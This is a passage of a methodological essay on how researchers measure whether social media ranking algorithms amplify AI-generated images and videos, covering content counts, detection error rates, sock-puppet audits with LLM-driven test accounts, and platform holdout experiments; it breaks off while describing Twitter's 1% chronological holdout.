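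On TikTok, 183 of 720 results (25%) contained AI-generated images or video on 16 June, and 161 of 690 (23%) did ten days later. On Instagram, the coders counted 19 of 690 (just under 3%), although the report's text gives 4.9%. These totals include repeats. About 31% of the TikTok results were videos that also appeared in another search, and counting them each time makes sense if the aim is to measure exposure.

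The figure depends heavily on the search terms. In the breakdown by hashtag, 42% of results for the Polish #papież were AI-generated, while none of those for the Spanish #papa were, largely because "papá" also means "dad" and the search returned videos about fatherhood. The researchers also chose their topics partly because AI images about them, such as one of the pope in a designer coat, had already gone viral. A quarter is therefore probably too high for a typical search.

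AI Forensics also checked whether AI videos ranked higher or lower within the results, and found no strong correlation. Of all the counts in this section, this comes closest to a test of ranking, but it covers only videos that had already reached the top 30. A search algorithm that halved or doubled the number of AI videos reaching the top 30, then ranked them like any other video, would give the same result.

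AI videos got about 1.15 times as many shares as other videos in the sample, so a ranking algorithm that predicts sharing might favour them. Of the 140 distinct AI videos, 121 came from accounts whose last ten posts were all AI imagery. The researchers call these "Agentic AI Accounts", although ten AI posts in a row don't show that software runs the account.

### Misleading posts that people actually saw

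A count of search results treats a video with 200 views like one with 2 million. SIMODS, a European project led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, avoids this by sampling posts in proportion to their views. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. The team gathered about 3.3 million posts, mostly through keyword searches on the war in Ukraine, climate, health, migration and national politics. From these, it sampled 500 posts per platform and country.

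Professional fact-checkers decided which posts were false or misleading, then which of those contained AI-generated images or video. These made up 24% of the misleading posts on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X and 2.6% on Instagram. The fact-checkers found none on LinkedIn.

These are shares of misleading posts, not of all posts. On TikTok, about 25% of the sampled posts were misleading, so roughly 6% of the whole sample was both misleading and AI-generated. The same calculation for YouTube gives about 2%. Nobody checked whether the accurate posts were AI-generated, so the data can't show whether AI-generated posts are misleading more often than others.

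The choice of keywords also raises the totals. Half of them were ambiguous terms, such as "vaccine side effects", or terms that people mostly use in false claims, such as "climate scam". The fact-checkers dropped any of these keywords if the first 20 results contained no viral misinformation. The 25% therefore applies to posts matching keywords chosen partly to find misinformation, and an ordinary TikTok feed would contain far less of it.

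Science Feedback's team found no AI items on LinkedIn, whereas Pangram, a company that makes AI detectors, found signs of AI in 41% of LinkedIn posts, according to *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* (Hutchinson, 2026). Both figures could be right. Science Feedback's team counted only images and video, because people can't reliably spot AI-written text by eye, and only within misleading posts, which were about 1% of the LinkedIn sample.

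### Why a count is not amplification

Kapwing says it can't tell whether its YouTube result comes from the algorithm or from the number of uploads, and that only Google can.

The most obvious missing figure is the supply share, though a rough upper guess is possible for TikTok. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimated that text-to-video services will generate 6.2 to 9.5 billion videos in 2026. They combined their own measurements of two services with published figures from six other providers, including 3.8 billion videos from Grok Imagine. Steel and colleagues estimated that people posted 269 million times on TikTok on one day in April 2024, or about 98 billion times a year. If every AI video generated in 2026 went onto TikTok once, AI videos would make up about 6% to 10% of a year's posts at that rate.

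Kapwing's 59% is far above that, which suggests that TikTok showed its account much more AI video than a random sample of uploads would contain. I wouldn't put a number on the ratio, though, because the estimate of generated videos leaves out AI avatars, AI editing of real footage and AI voiceovers, some of which Kapwing counted. Uploaders can also post the same clip many times, and people have certainly changed how much they post since 2024.

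A random draw is an especially poor baseline for a new account, because TikTok starts new users on popular videos for a broad audience, adjusted for language and location. A chronological baseline can't be used at all, because a new account follows nobody and its chronological feed would be empty. Kapwing measured TikTok's default feed, which changes for most users as the ranking adapts to them. An established user may see much more or much less AI video than the default feed shows.

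Science Feedback also draws a conclusion about amplification from a different measure, interactions per post per thousand followers. Accounts that repeatedly post misinformation get about 11 times as many as credible accounts on YouTube, and about 10 times as many on X. Science Feedback calls this "misinformation premium" an indicator of algorithmic amplification. But the premium compares two kinds of account under one ranking, so it resembles an origin comparison, and it is based on likes, comments and shares instead of impressions. Outrage could produce a large premium even in a chronological feed. The premium also covers unreliable accounts in general, and most of their misleading posts contained no AI imagery that the fact-checkers could see.

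The counts above each come from a single condition, so they provide no comparison. Some audits get one by adding a second test account that behaves differently from the first.

### Recognising AI-generated items

Every method of identifying AI-generated items has a sensitivity, the share of AI items it catches, and a false-positive rate, the share of human-made items it wrongly flags.

**Platform labels** are the easiest method to use, but they miss most AI items. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). In March 2026 it repeated the test with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Labelling was still inconsistent, though LinkedIn and Pinterest did best. Because Indicator made every item itself, the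 test is a clean measure of sensitivity. It included no human-made items, so it can't measure false positives.

Other estimates of labelling differ widely. Science Feedback found a visible label on only 16.5% of the AI items among misleading posts. Its platform figures are 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook, 0.9% for YouTube and zero elsewhere. These must be shares of all the AI items, not of each platform's own, because an overall rate can't be higher than the highest platform's rate. All the figures would fit a sample of 109 AI items with 15 labelled on TikTok, 2 on Facebook and 1 on YouTube. TikTok's own rate would then be higher than 14%.

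AI Forensics found labels or written disclosures on 42% of AI videos on TikTok in its first collection and 59% in its second. Creators had added all but one of the official labels themselves. Labels appeared on 53% of videos made wholly of AI imagery but only 17% of those that mixed AI with real footage. A study that relies on labels will therefore mostly find fully AI-generated videos whose creators chose to label them.

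**Embedded provenance data** is a note that an AI tool writes into a file to record that the item is AI-generated. Platforms can read the note and add a label automatically, but tools write it in different places. According to IPTC, which maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata, Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta AI records the origin in an IPTC field, which those three platforms apparently don't check. OpenAI and Google use another standard, C2PA. A difference between two platforms in the amount of labelled AI content could therefore reflect which provenance data each one reads.

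**Watermarks** are signals in the image or sound, so they can survive when the metadata is lost. Google adds one called SynthID to videos from its Veo 3 model, but two months after Google announced a tool for checking it, AI Forensics could only join a waiting list. AI Forensics also found videos that had a visible "veo" mark but no label. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found six, and fooled five of them. A company's detector usually recognises only that company's output, so a researcher would need detectors from most of the thirteen to cover a feed.

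**Detectors** that work on any item use its appearance or wording to estimate whether a model made it. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied two of them to posts about the 2024 US election. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each image was AI-generated, and trained a smaller model to classify text. The detectors flagged 12.3% of images and 1.4% of texts. In tests, each had an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. F1 combines the share of AI-generated items caught with the share of flagged items that are AI-generated.

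Detectors with the same F1 score can have different error rates, so the same share of flagged images can correspond to different true shares of AI images. On a test set that is half AI, a detector could score 0.96 by catching every AI image and wrongly flagging 8.3% of the others, or by catching 92% of AI images and never flagging a human-made one. If the detector flags 12.3% of images on X, the true share is about 4% in the first case and about 13% in the second.

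The text detector's test scores may not carry over to real posts. If its two error rates were equal, an F1 of 0.96 would mean 4% false positives, and it would flag about 4% of tweets even if people had written all of them. It flagged 1.4%, so its false-positive rate on real tweets must have been 1.4% or less. The true share of AI tweets could be near zero or, if the detector missed many of them, well above 1.4%.

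**Human raters** can use context that detectors lack, such as a hand with six fingers or an implausible event, but few studies measure how often they are right. The AI Forensics coders disagreed on about 10% of a first sample and, after discussing it, on about 4% of later ones. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, because two coders fooled by the same video would still agree. The AI Forensics coders also left about 3.7% of TikTok items as unclear, so the AI share could have been up to about four points higher even if their other labels were correct.

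Scores on tests of human accuracy depend on the clips used, as they do for detectors. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which links overconfidence in spotting AI video with people's intentions to share, used clips without sound and excluded AI videos that looked artificial overall. People would probably do better in a real feed, where a flat synthetic voice often reveals that a video is AI-generated. They would do worse as the generators improve, so a method that catches only "obvious" AI, as Kapwing's did, will miss more each year.

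### How errors change the ratio

The share of items that a method flags follows from its two error rates:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose AI items make up 10% of a baseline feed and 20% of the ranked feed, so the true ratio is 2. A detector correctly flags 70% of AI items and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In the baseline feed, it flags 7% of all items correctly and 4.5% wrongly, 11.5% in total. In the ranked feed, it flags 14% correctly and 4% wrongly, 18% in total. The measured ratio is 18 ÷ 11.5, about 1.57.

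| Case | True AI share, baseline and ranked | Sensitivity, baseline and ranked | False positives | Observed shares | True ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses only | 10%, 20% | 70%, 70% | 0% | 7%, 14% | 2 | 2 |
| Misses and false positives | 10%, 20% | 70%, 70% | 5% | 11.5%, 18% | 2 | 1.57 |
| Very rare AI content | 0.5%, 1% | 70%, 70% | 5% | 5.3%, 5.7% | 2 | 1.06 |
| Better detection in the ranked feed | 10%, 10% | 60%, 80% | 5% | 10.5%, 12.5% | 1 | 1.19 |
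| Worse detection in the ranked feed | 10%, 20% | 80%, 40% | 5% | 12.5%, 12% | 2 | 0.96 |

If a detection method misses the same fraction of AI items in both feeds, the misses don't change the ratio of the two AI shares, because the fraction cancels. False positives add nearly the same amount to both shares, which pulls the ratio towards 1, most strongly where AI content is rare. A method that catches a third of AI items and almost never flags a human-made one can therefore measure the ratio more accurately than one that catches 70% with a 5% false positive rate.

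Researchers who know the error rates can correct for them, as epidemiologists do with imperfect diagnostic tests, by solving the equation for the true share:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the right error rates, the correction turns 11.5% and 18% back into 10% and 20%, a ratio of 2. But the result is sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate. If the true rate is 5% and the researcher assumes 3%, the corrected ratio is about 1.8. If the researcher assumes 8%, it is about 2.9.

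Correcting the counts with the same pair of error rates for both feeds does not help when detection works better in one feed than in the other. In the fourth row of the table, the ranking treats AI items like any others, yet the study reports 19% amplification. This could easily happen, because a ranked feed contains more viral videos, and viral AI videos usually have comments pointing out that they are AI. A rater scrolling through the live app sees those comments, but has only the video when judging an obscure upload. AI Forensics guarded against part of this problem by hiding labels, hashtags and captions from its coders.

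Labels can also understate amplification. Uploaders who chase views have a reason to leave labels off, and if their items do rank higher, labels will identify a smaller share of the AI items in the ranked feed. In the last row, a real doubling does not show up in the labeled counts.

Between AI Forensics' two TikTok collections, ten days apart, the share of videos that coders identified as AI-generated fell slightly, from 25% to 23%, while the fraction of those videos carrying a label rose from 42% to 59%. Counting only labelled videos would have made the AI share appear to rise from roughly 11% to 14%, an increase of more than a quarter.

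The remedy is to measure sensitivity separately in each feed. Reliably telling a sensitivity of 60% from one of 80% takes about 80 known AI items per feed, and if a tenth of a feed is AI, finding them means checking about 800 videos in each. Establishing which items are AI is harder. Indicator knew because it made its own, but videos from test accounts seldom go viral, so this approach gives little information about the popular items in a ranked feed.

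## Audits with test accounts

Kapwing made each of its counts with a single new account, so it measured the share of AI videos but had nothing to compare it with. Researchers can get a comparison by running several accounts that differ in one respect and recording what the platform shows each. A script or an AI agent operates these "sock-puppet" accounts, and the platform doesn't need to cooperate. So far auditors have mostly used this method to measure political or toxic content, but with some changes the same designs would work for AI-generated content.

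### How an audit is built

Auditors first create the accounts, which platforms make difficult. YouTube may require a CAPTCHA or a working phone number for each one. Auditors must also pick a location and usually send each account's traffic through a server there, because feeds depend heavily on where the user seems to be.

Each account needs a viewing history for the ranking algorithm to use. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) had each account watch 32 videos, either obscure ones from fringe communities or popular ones on the same subjects. They played one more video and followed the recommendations from there. That last video affected the recommendations much more than the 32 before it, because YouTube's recommender depends strongly on recent viewing. An auditor who trained an account on AI videos and then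 started from an AI video would mainly measure the response to the starting video.

Next, the auditor chooses a rule for how the account will behave, for example "watch cooking videos to the end and leave everything else after two seconds". The rule holds user behaviour constant, as Stray and colleagues' definition of amplification requires. The software records every item the app displays, with its author and the time, which gives a direct count of impressions.

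Finally, the auditor repeats the test under a second condition. If that condition is a different feed on the same platform, the comparison gives an amplification ratio. If the ranking stays the same and the accounts follow a different rule of behaviour, the comparison shows how strongly the ranking responds to what a person does. Auditors often call both results "amplification", though they measure different things.

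Two accounts that have the same history and follow the same rule still get different feeds, partly because platforms are always testing changes on some of their users. A single pair of accounts is therefore weak evidence. Chandio and colleagues ran at least eight identical crawls for each setting they tested. They also kept paired crawls within a few seconds of each other, since new uploads constantly change what YouTube can recommend.

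### Bots that copy real people

A bot that clicks on whatever YouTube recommends may end up watching a lot of partisan video, but we can learn little from this about the recommender's effect unless we know what a person would have watched otherwise. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian et al., 2023) used real people's viewing histories for that comparison. The study drew sequences of 120 consecutive YouTube videos from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. It used 125 of these sequences, 32 from people who watched almost only centrist news and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right channels.

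For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all of them. One bot then kept copying the person for another 60 videos, while the other three stopped. Of those three, one always played the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. With repeats, the team collected 1,304 runs of 120 videos.

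The team scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, with 0 as the centre, higher scores further to the right, and a standard deviation of 0.08. It then calculated:

preference = average score of videos the copying bot watched − average score of videos the rule-following bot watched

The gap was positive for all three rules, meaning that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied. In the regression, the gap starts at 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for random sidebar videos. It grew by 0.002 to 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60, or by roughly one standard deviation for someone who had watched 30 of them. The four paths hardly differed for centrist viewers. The team concluded that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, moderated what people watched.

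In a second experiment, bots copied a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

With an AI label in place of the partisan score, this design would show whether YouTube's recommendations contain more AI videos than people choose to watch on their own. Suppose that, of the last 60 videos each bot watches, 6 are AI videos for the copying bot, 12 for the bot that plays the top sidebar video, and 5 for the homepage bot. Following the sidebar would then double this person's exposure to AI videos, while following the homepage would slightly reduce it. The switching experiment would be just as useful because it would measure how long YouTube keeps recommending AI videos after someone stops watching them. The Reddit users who complained of pressing "not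 interested" hundreds of times were describing this problem.

The people in the panel surely found many of their videos through YouTube's recommendations, so the copying bot does not show what they would watch without a recommender. The gap instead compares following the recommendations with using YouTube normally, a weakness that matters more for some questions than for others.

Two more problems would arise with AI content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their bots in early 2023 on histories that were sometimes more than a year old. That was acceptable for political channels, but a year-old history would contain far fewer AI videos than one from last month. On TikTok's For You page, the viewer never chooses the next video, so a bot would have little independent choice to copy apart from how long the person watched each one.

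### Accounts that an AI model operates

Test accounts that copy real people can represent only the people in the data. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues invented users instead. They wrote 14 personas by combining census data on age, gender, race, education and location with the Pew Research Center's political types for American voters. Each persona had 80 accounts on X, for a total of 1,120.

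From 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November, each account browsed for about ten minutes eight times a day, four times on the For You feed and four on the Following feed, which was still chronological at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o read the text of each post along with the account's persona and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The prompt encouraged it to interact with at least one in every five posts. The accounts saw more than 200,000 posts.

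The team measured amplification as a percentage change in share:

amplification = (share in For You ÷ share in Following − 1) × 100%

The points in the last column of the table follow from the first two.

| Type of post | Share in Following | Amplification (95% interval) | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% (+9.1 to +19.8) | +5.4 |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% (+15.8 to +31.9) | +3.5 |
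| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (−14.6 to +2.1) | −0.4 |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% (+23.7 to +41.6) | +4.5 |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% (+14.4 to +69.7) | +1.5 |

Toxic posts had the largest percentage increase, but political posts gained the most space in the feed. These averages combine personas with very different results. For the left-leaning personas, the For You feed contained 80.3% more toxic posts than the Following feed, while for the right-leaning ones there was no clear difference.

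For AI-generated posts, the choice between percentages and points would matter even more, because the starting share might be tiny. If AI posts made up 0.2% of the Following feed and 1% of For You, amplification would be +400%, but a user would see less than one extra AI post per hundred. On many days, an account's Following feed would contain no AI posts, and the ratio would be undefined. The team had this problem with toxic posts and used the difference in points for its day-by-day analysis. An audit of AI content should report both the percentage and the difference in points.

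The two feeds also draw on different posts, since only For You includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The +14.2% therefore reflects differences in both the ranking and the pool of posts, as the team acknowledges. With AI content, the difference in pool could easily account for most of the result, because Following leaves out accounts without followers. Users could still learn from the audit what to expect when they switch tabs, but it wouldn't show that X's model scores AI posts higher than other posts.

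The design also separates the effects of a user's behavior from the effects of their profile. Within each persona, a quarter of the accounts had a matching profile, and the rest gave X a different age, gender or location while GPT-4o behaved in the same way. Averaged over all personas, these changes made little difference. Within individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant at the 5% level, about twice the roughly 13 expected by chance. An auditor could use the same method to test whether X shows more AI images to accounts that list an earlier birth date but behave identically.

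The team argues that GPT-4o can stand in for a human user as long as it acts consistently and realistically enough to trigger personalization, because any quirk of the model affects every version of a persona equally and cancels out. That is convincing for comparisons between profiles. For the comparison between feeds, the team concedes that the model's habits may shape what X learns to show. This would be a particular problem in an audit of AI content. If GPT-4o liked AI-written posts more often than people do, its accounts would teach X to show more of them, and auditors would wrongly attribute the effect of the model's choices to the platform.

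### How quickly a feed follows an interest

Many people who see AI videos they dislike want to know whether watching one to the end led TikTok to show them more. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, measured this kind of response for two harmless subjects, gaming and food. They ran 42 bots between June and August 2024, assigning a third to gaming, a third to food and a third to both. The bots used GPT-3.5 Turbo to classify whether each video's description and hashtags matched their assigned interest. If they matched, the bot liked the video, replayed it one to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise, it moved on after 5% to 10% of the video. Most bots watched around 3,000 videos over a week.

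On average, the share of matching videos began to climb after about 66 videos for gaming bots, 140 for food bots and 93 for bots with both interests, or roughly half an hour to an hour of viewing. Over the whole week, 67.4% of the videos that the gaming bots saw were about gaming, and 52.3% of those that the food bots saw were about food. Matching videos also tended to have fewer likes than the others, so the feeds moved towards less popular videos as they became more personal.

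Baumann and colleagues used two baselines, the share of matching videos before the climb began and the share that bots with the opposite interest saw. In the first five gaming runs, food videos made up 2.3% to 3.6% of the feed, so an interest in food multiplied the food share by about 15 to 23. This probably exaggerates the effect, because the gaming bots skipped food videos and so trained TikTok to show them fewer. Bots with no interests would have been a better baseline, but TikTok removed all the ones the team created.

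These ratios compare two kinds of user under one ranking. They show that TikTok responds strongly to an interest in gaming, but not whether its ranking gives gaming videos more exposure than another ranking would. A similar audit for AI content would measure how many AI videos a person has to watch before they fill the feed, and whether skipping them removes them as quickly. Its bots would need to examine the videos themselves, since descriptions and hashtags often don't indicate that a video is AI-generated.

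Real people have several interests, which compete for space in their feeds. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts controlled by GPT-4.1, which worked from each video's description and a transcript of its sound. To give an account an interest, they had it search for a subject and watch 25 videos about it. The account then spent an hour a day on the For You page, watching, liking and bookmarking relevant videos and skipping the rest after a second or two.

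When the team seeded accounts with both cooking and a divisive subject, cooking took over the feed. When it seeded only the divisive subject but let the accounts watch any cooking videos that turned up, the results varied by subject. Over 15 days, the accounts seeded with US politics saw 5,117 videos on that subject, compared with 735 for the flat-earth theory, 126 for vaccination and 6 for climate change.

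A difference in supply could explain this, so the team checked how often people had used the most popular hashtags on each subject. Vaccination and US politics had similar totals, around 20 to 30 million uses, yet TikTok recommended about 40 times as many videos on politics. The team takes this as a sign that supply isn't the whole explanation. The check is rough because a hashtag total includes videos from years ago, and the vaccination videos may have been mostly old by September 2025, when those accounts were running. The same check wouldn't work in an audit of AI videos, since most of them carry no hashtag that identifies them.

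### Would another team get the same result?

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat earlier audits of which actions influence TikTok's feed (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). The work took about nine person-months. One of the earlier teams had published incomplete code, another team's code was no longer available, and the papers left out details such as how long the bots watched each video. In one case, the original bots had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the other videos.

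The results also changed. The earlier audits had found that following an account was the strongest signal to TikTok, while Mosnar and colleagues found that watching was stronger. Whether feeds looked personalized depended on the measure. When accounts watched randomly chosen videos for longer, the hashtags in their feeds became less similar to those in an ordinary account's feed, which suggests personalization. But the usual sign of personalization is a move towards less popular videos, and the popularity of the ordinary account's videos fell by 38%, against 2% for the account giving TikTok extra signals.

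The team also measured how much the feeds of two identical accounts differ. It scored hashtag overlap as the number of hashtags two videos share divided by the number that appear on either one. Pairs of accounts that behaved identically averaged 10%, compared with 35% in the earlier study. An auditor who compared an account that watches AI videos with one that skips them would therefore find very different feeds even if that difference had no effect on TikTok's recommendations.

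European law lets users request their data from TikTok, and doing so for the test accounts revealed a more basic fault. The watch history was almost complete, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary people who used only the website. Baumann and colleagues and Pecher and colleagues also ran their bots in a web browser, so TikTok may have ignored many of their likes and follows as well. Their feeds adapted anyway, which suggests that the feeds responded mainly to what the bots watched. Platforms also try to block bots. TikTok banned five of Mosnar's accounts during the audit and fifteen afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the team gave up.

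Researchers disagree on whether audits can use browser cookies instead of real accounts. Chandio and colleagues found cookies a workable and much cheaper substitute on YouTube. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that YouTube treated logged-out browsers differently, and used real accounts throughout.

The method is still useful despite these limits. Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their tests with fresh accounts soon afterwards and found no significant differences, so their results were stable over a short period. They recommend running audits continuously, with public code and data. Continuous audits seem essential for AI content because both the videos and the platforms' rules about them change within months.

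### Settings that change the answer

Auditors have to decide how many accounts each bot follows and how far it scrolls. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) tested how much these decisions matter by simulating a platform like Twitter. They trained a model on timelines donated by volunteers to predict likes and retweets. They then built two feeds for each of 6,363 real users, one in order of predicted engagement and one in chronological order. Both feeds contained only posts from accounts the user followed, so unlike the audit on X, they compared two rankings of the same pool.

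Three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts. An audit whose bots followed 10 to 100 would have found that the typical post was 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one. With numbers of accounts typical of real users, the figures were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. The typical post in the ranked feed was therefore 1.7 or 5.8 times as old as in the chronological feed, depending on the number of accounts followed, which most auditors choose for convenience.

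The difference in author diversity also depended on scrolling distance. The ranked feed had 40% less author diversity than the chronological feed in the first ten posts, and 30% less at realistic session lengths (a median of 30 posts).

The result of an audit of AI content that used a chronological baseline would depend heavily on how many accounts its bot followed. Suppose the bot follows 50 accounts. One posts 100 AI images a day, and each of the others makes two posts a day, none of them AI images. AI images would make up about half of the chronological feed. If the bot followed 500 accounts, including the same high-volume one, they would make up 9%. If AI images were 15% of the ranked feed in both cases, the ratio of ranked to chronological share would be 0.3 in the first audit and about 1.6 in the second.

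In one case, the simulation also found that the ranked feed increased impressions but reduced reach. Far-left users saw 34% more posts from a far-left party's members of parliament in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but 10% fewer of these users saw any such post. The same could easily happen with AI videos if a ranking shows them mostly to the viewers who watch them.

Simulations also have problems with realism. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not try to reproduce Twitter's algorithm, and their amplification figures for politicians ranged from 12% to 108%, whereas Twitter's researchers had reported figures consistently above 100%. But the simulation doesn't need to match Twitter to show that these settings change an audit's result.

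### Supply and the 2024 election audit

The best-known recent audit of TikTok shows how hard it is to rule out differences in supply. A team at New York University Abu Dhabi ran it for 27 weeks before and just after the 2024 US election (*Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, Springer Nature Communities). Every week the team set up 21 phones with new accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Most of the accounts watched up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, then scrolled the For You page for six days. According to Dolan (2026), in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, these accounts watched the first ten seconds of each recommended video.

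The accounts collected more than 280,000 videos. Accounts that started with Republican channels received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side than the Republican accounts did, most of it attacking Democrats. Attacks on Democrats made up 14.2% of what the Democratic accounts saw, while attacks on Republicans made up 5.8% of what the Republican accounts saw.

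TikTok's ranking could have favoured these videos, or creators could have uploaded more of them. The gap between 14.2% and 5.8% would also have appeared if the ranking had treated every political video alike and creators had uploaded about 2.4 times as many attacks on Democrats as on Republicans.

The team matched the Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes, so that the test accounts began with comparably popular material. It also built 48 models to test whether likes, comments, shares or follower counts could explain the skew, and the real skew was well above every model's prediction. The results held in all three states. In a survey of 1,008 American TikTok users, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing favourable content about their own side.

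These replies address the popularity of videos but not their supply. A model of likes and shares corrects for how appealing each video is, but not for how many videos of each kind existed. The test accounts in all three states and the people in the survey were shown videos from the same national stock. The team partly accepts this objection. It calls the supply of partisan content uneven, and says it can't tell whether the skew comes from TikTok's design or from the algorithm's response to what people upload.

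Pecher and colleagues later found a skew in the other direction. In January 2026 they seeded four accounts with videos from both sides of US politics, and the feeds settled at a point where roughly 85% to 90% of the political videos were left-leaning. They suggest that events in the United States at the time may have contributed. A reversal within about fifteen months is what one would expect if the skew followed the supply of videos, but four accounts are very few, and TikTok may have changed its algorithm between the two audits.

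### A design for AI-generated content

An auditor can directly measure the supply of AI video, which nobody did for the partisan videos of 2024. YouTube Shorts would be the easiest place to start, because drawing a random sample of uploads is far quicker there than on TikTok.

The audit would need three kinds of accounts running at the same time. They would treat human-made videos identically and differ only in how they respond to AI-generated ones.

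| Account | AI-generated videos | Other videos |
|---|---|---|
| Watcher | plays every one to the end | plays 30%, at random |
| Skipper | leaves every one after two seconds | plays 30%, at random |
| Indifferent | plays 30%, at random | plays 30%, at random |

The indifferent account replaces the neutral bots that TikTok removed from Baumann's study. It plays some videos to the end and skips others, so it should look more human than a bot that treats every video the same way.

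The auditor could give the accounts identical starting points by running one account for a few days and then copying it. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's feed controls, clones its test accounts in this way. The auditor could test TikTok's slider for AI content with the same method, turning it down on one copy and leaving it unchanged on the other.

The number of accounts depends on how much identical accounts differ. In the first six gaming runs that Baumann and colleagues list, the share of gaming videos ranged from 53% to 66%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. If AI shares varied as much, an audit would need about 23 accounts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points:

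accounts per group ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)² = 15.7 × 36 ÷ 25 ≈ 23

Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 140 accounts. The Abu Dhabi team could use only 323 of its 567 attempted runs, so an auditor with similar losses would need to start with about 41 accounts of each kind.

Each account must recognise AI videos within a second or two, and it will make mistakes. Suppose the detector misses 30% of AI videos, and the accounts treat those like any other video. The watcher would then play 79% of the AI videos, the indifferent account 30% and the skipper 9%, so the accounts would still behave very differently. For the final count, people should take more time to check a sample of the recorded videos. These should be mixed with the random sample of uploads so that the people checking can't tell which sample a video came from.

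Suppose the results were as follows, with invented figures:

| Measure | AI share |
|---|---|
| Recent public uploads | 10% |
| Indifferent account | 18% |
| Watcher | 55% |
| Skipper | 12% |

The indifferent account sees 1.8 times the AI share of a random draw. A random sample of 1,000 uploads would estimate the 10% AI share only to within about 2 percentage points, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.2. The watcher sees about three times as much AI video as the indifferent account, which measures how the algorithm responds to interest. An account that skips every AI video sees a third less AI video than the indifferent account, but still slightly more than a random draw would contain.

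Part of the 1.8 could come from the subjects of the AI videos, so the auditor should also compare AI shares within each subject. A larger difficulty is that YouTube's model also learns from millions of other viewers, whose behaviour the auditor doesn't control. If they tend to finish AI videos, an indifferent account will get more of them. An auditor who sees only the feed can't distinguish this effect from a preference in the model for AI footage itself.

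All of these accounts would also be new. Morosini's personas and the Abu Dhabi phones had the same limitation, and both teams warn that long-standing users may see something different. Auditors could better imitate those users by combining the three rules with the method of Hosseinmardi and colleagues. Volunteers would donate their recent viewing histories, and the accounts would replay them. After that, one account would start watching AI videos and another would start skipping them.

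## Platform experiments that switch ranking off or change it

A platform can experiment on its own users, so it doesn't need accounts that imitate them. It moves a random sample of users to a different ranking and counts what each group sees. Some platforms keep a random group of users, called a holdout, off a ranking system for months or years so that they always have something to compare the system with.

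### What random assignment adds

Comparing people who chose a chronological feed with people who chose a ranked one would be misleading. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, surveyed American users of X in 2023 and found 24% of them on the chronological feed. Those users were older than the rest, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. If people who choose the chronological feed also follow fewer accounts that post AI images, the ranked feed will seem to amplify AI images even if the ranking has no effect.

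Randomly assigning users to large groups gives each group nearly the same mix of ages, interests, followed accounts and unmeasured traits. A difference in impressions too big to be chance must then come from the ranking. The platform also has data on people with years of history, whereas auditors' accounts are nearly always new.

Outside researchers rarely get to run these experiments. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, New York University's social media research centre, notes that such experiments generally need the platform's collaboration. Some teams avoid needing it by reordering feeds inside the user's browser, as Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

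### Twitter's 1% holdout

When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the chronological timeline as a holdout, and it randomly added new accounts to this group as people signed up. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared the holdout, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline. The researchers worked for Twitter or consulted for it, so they could use its logs.

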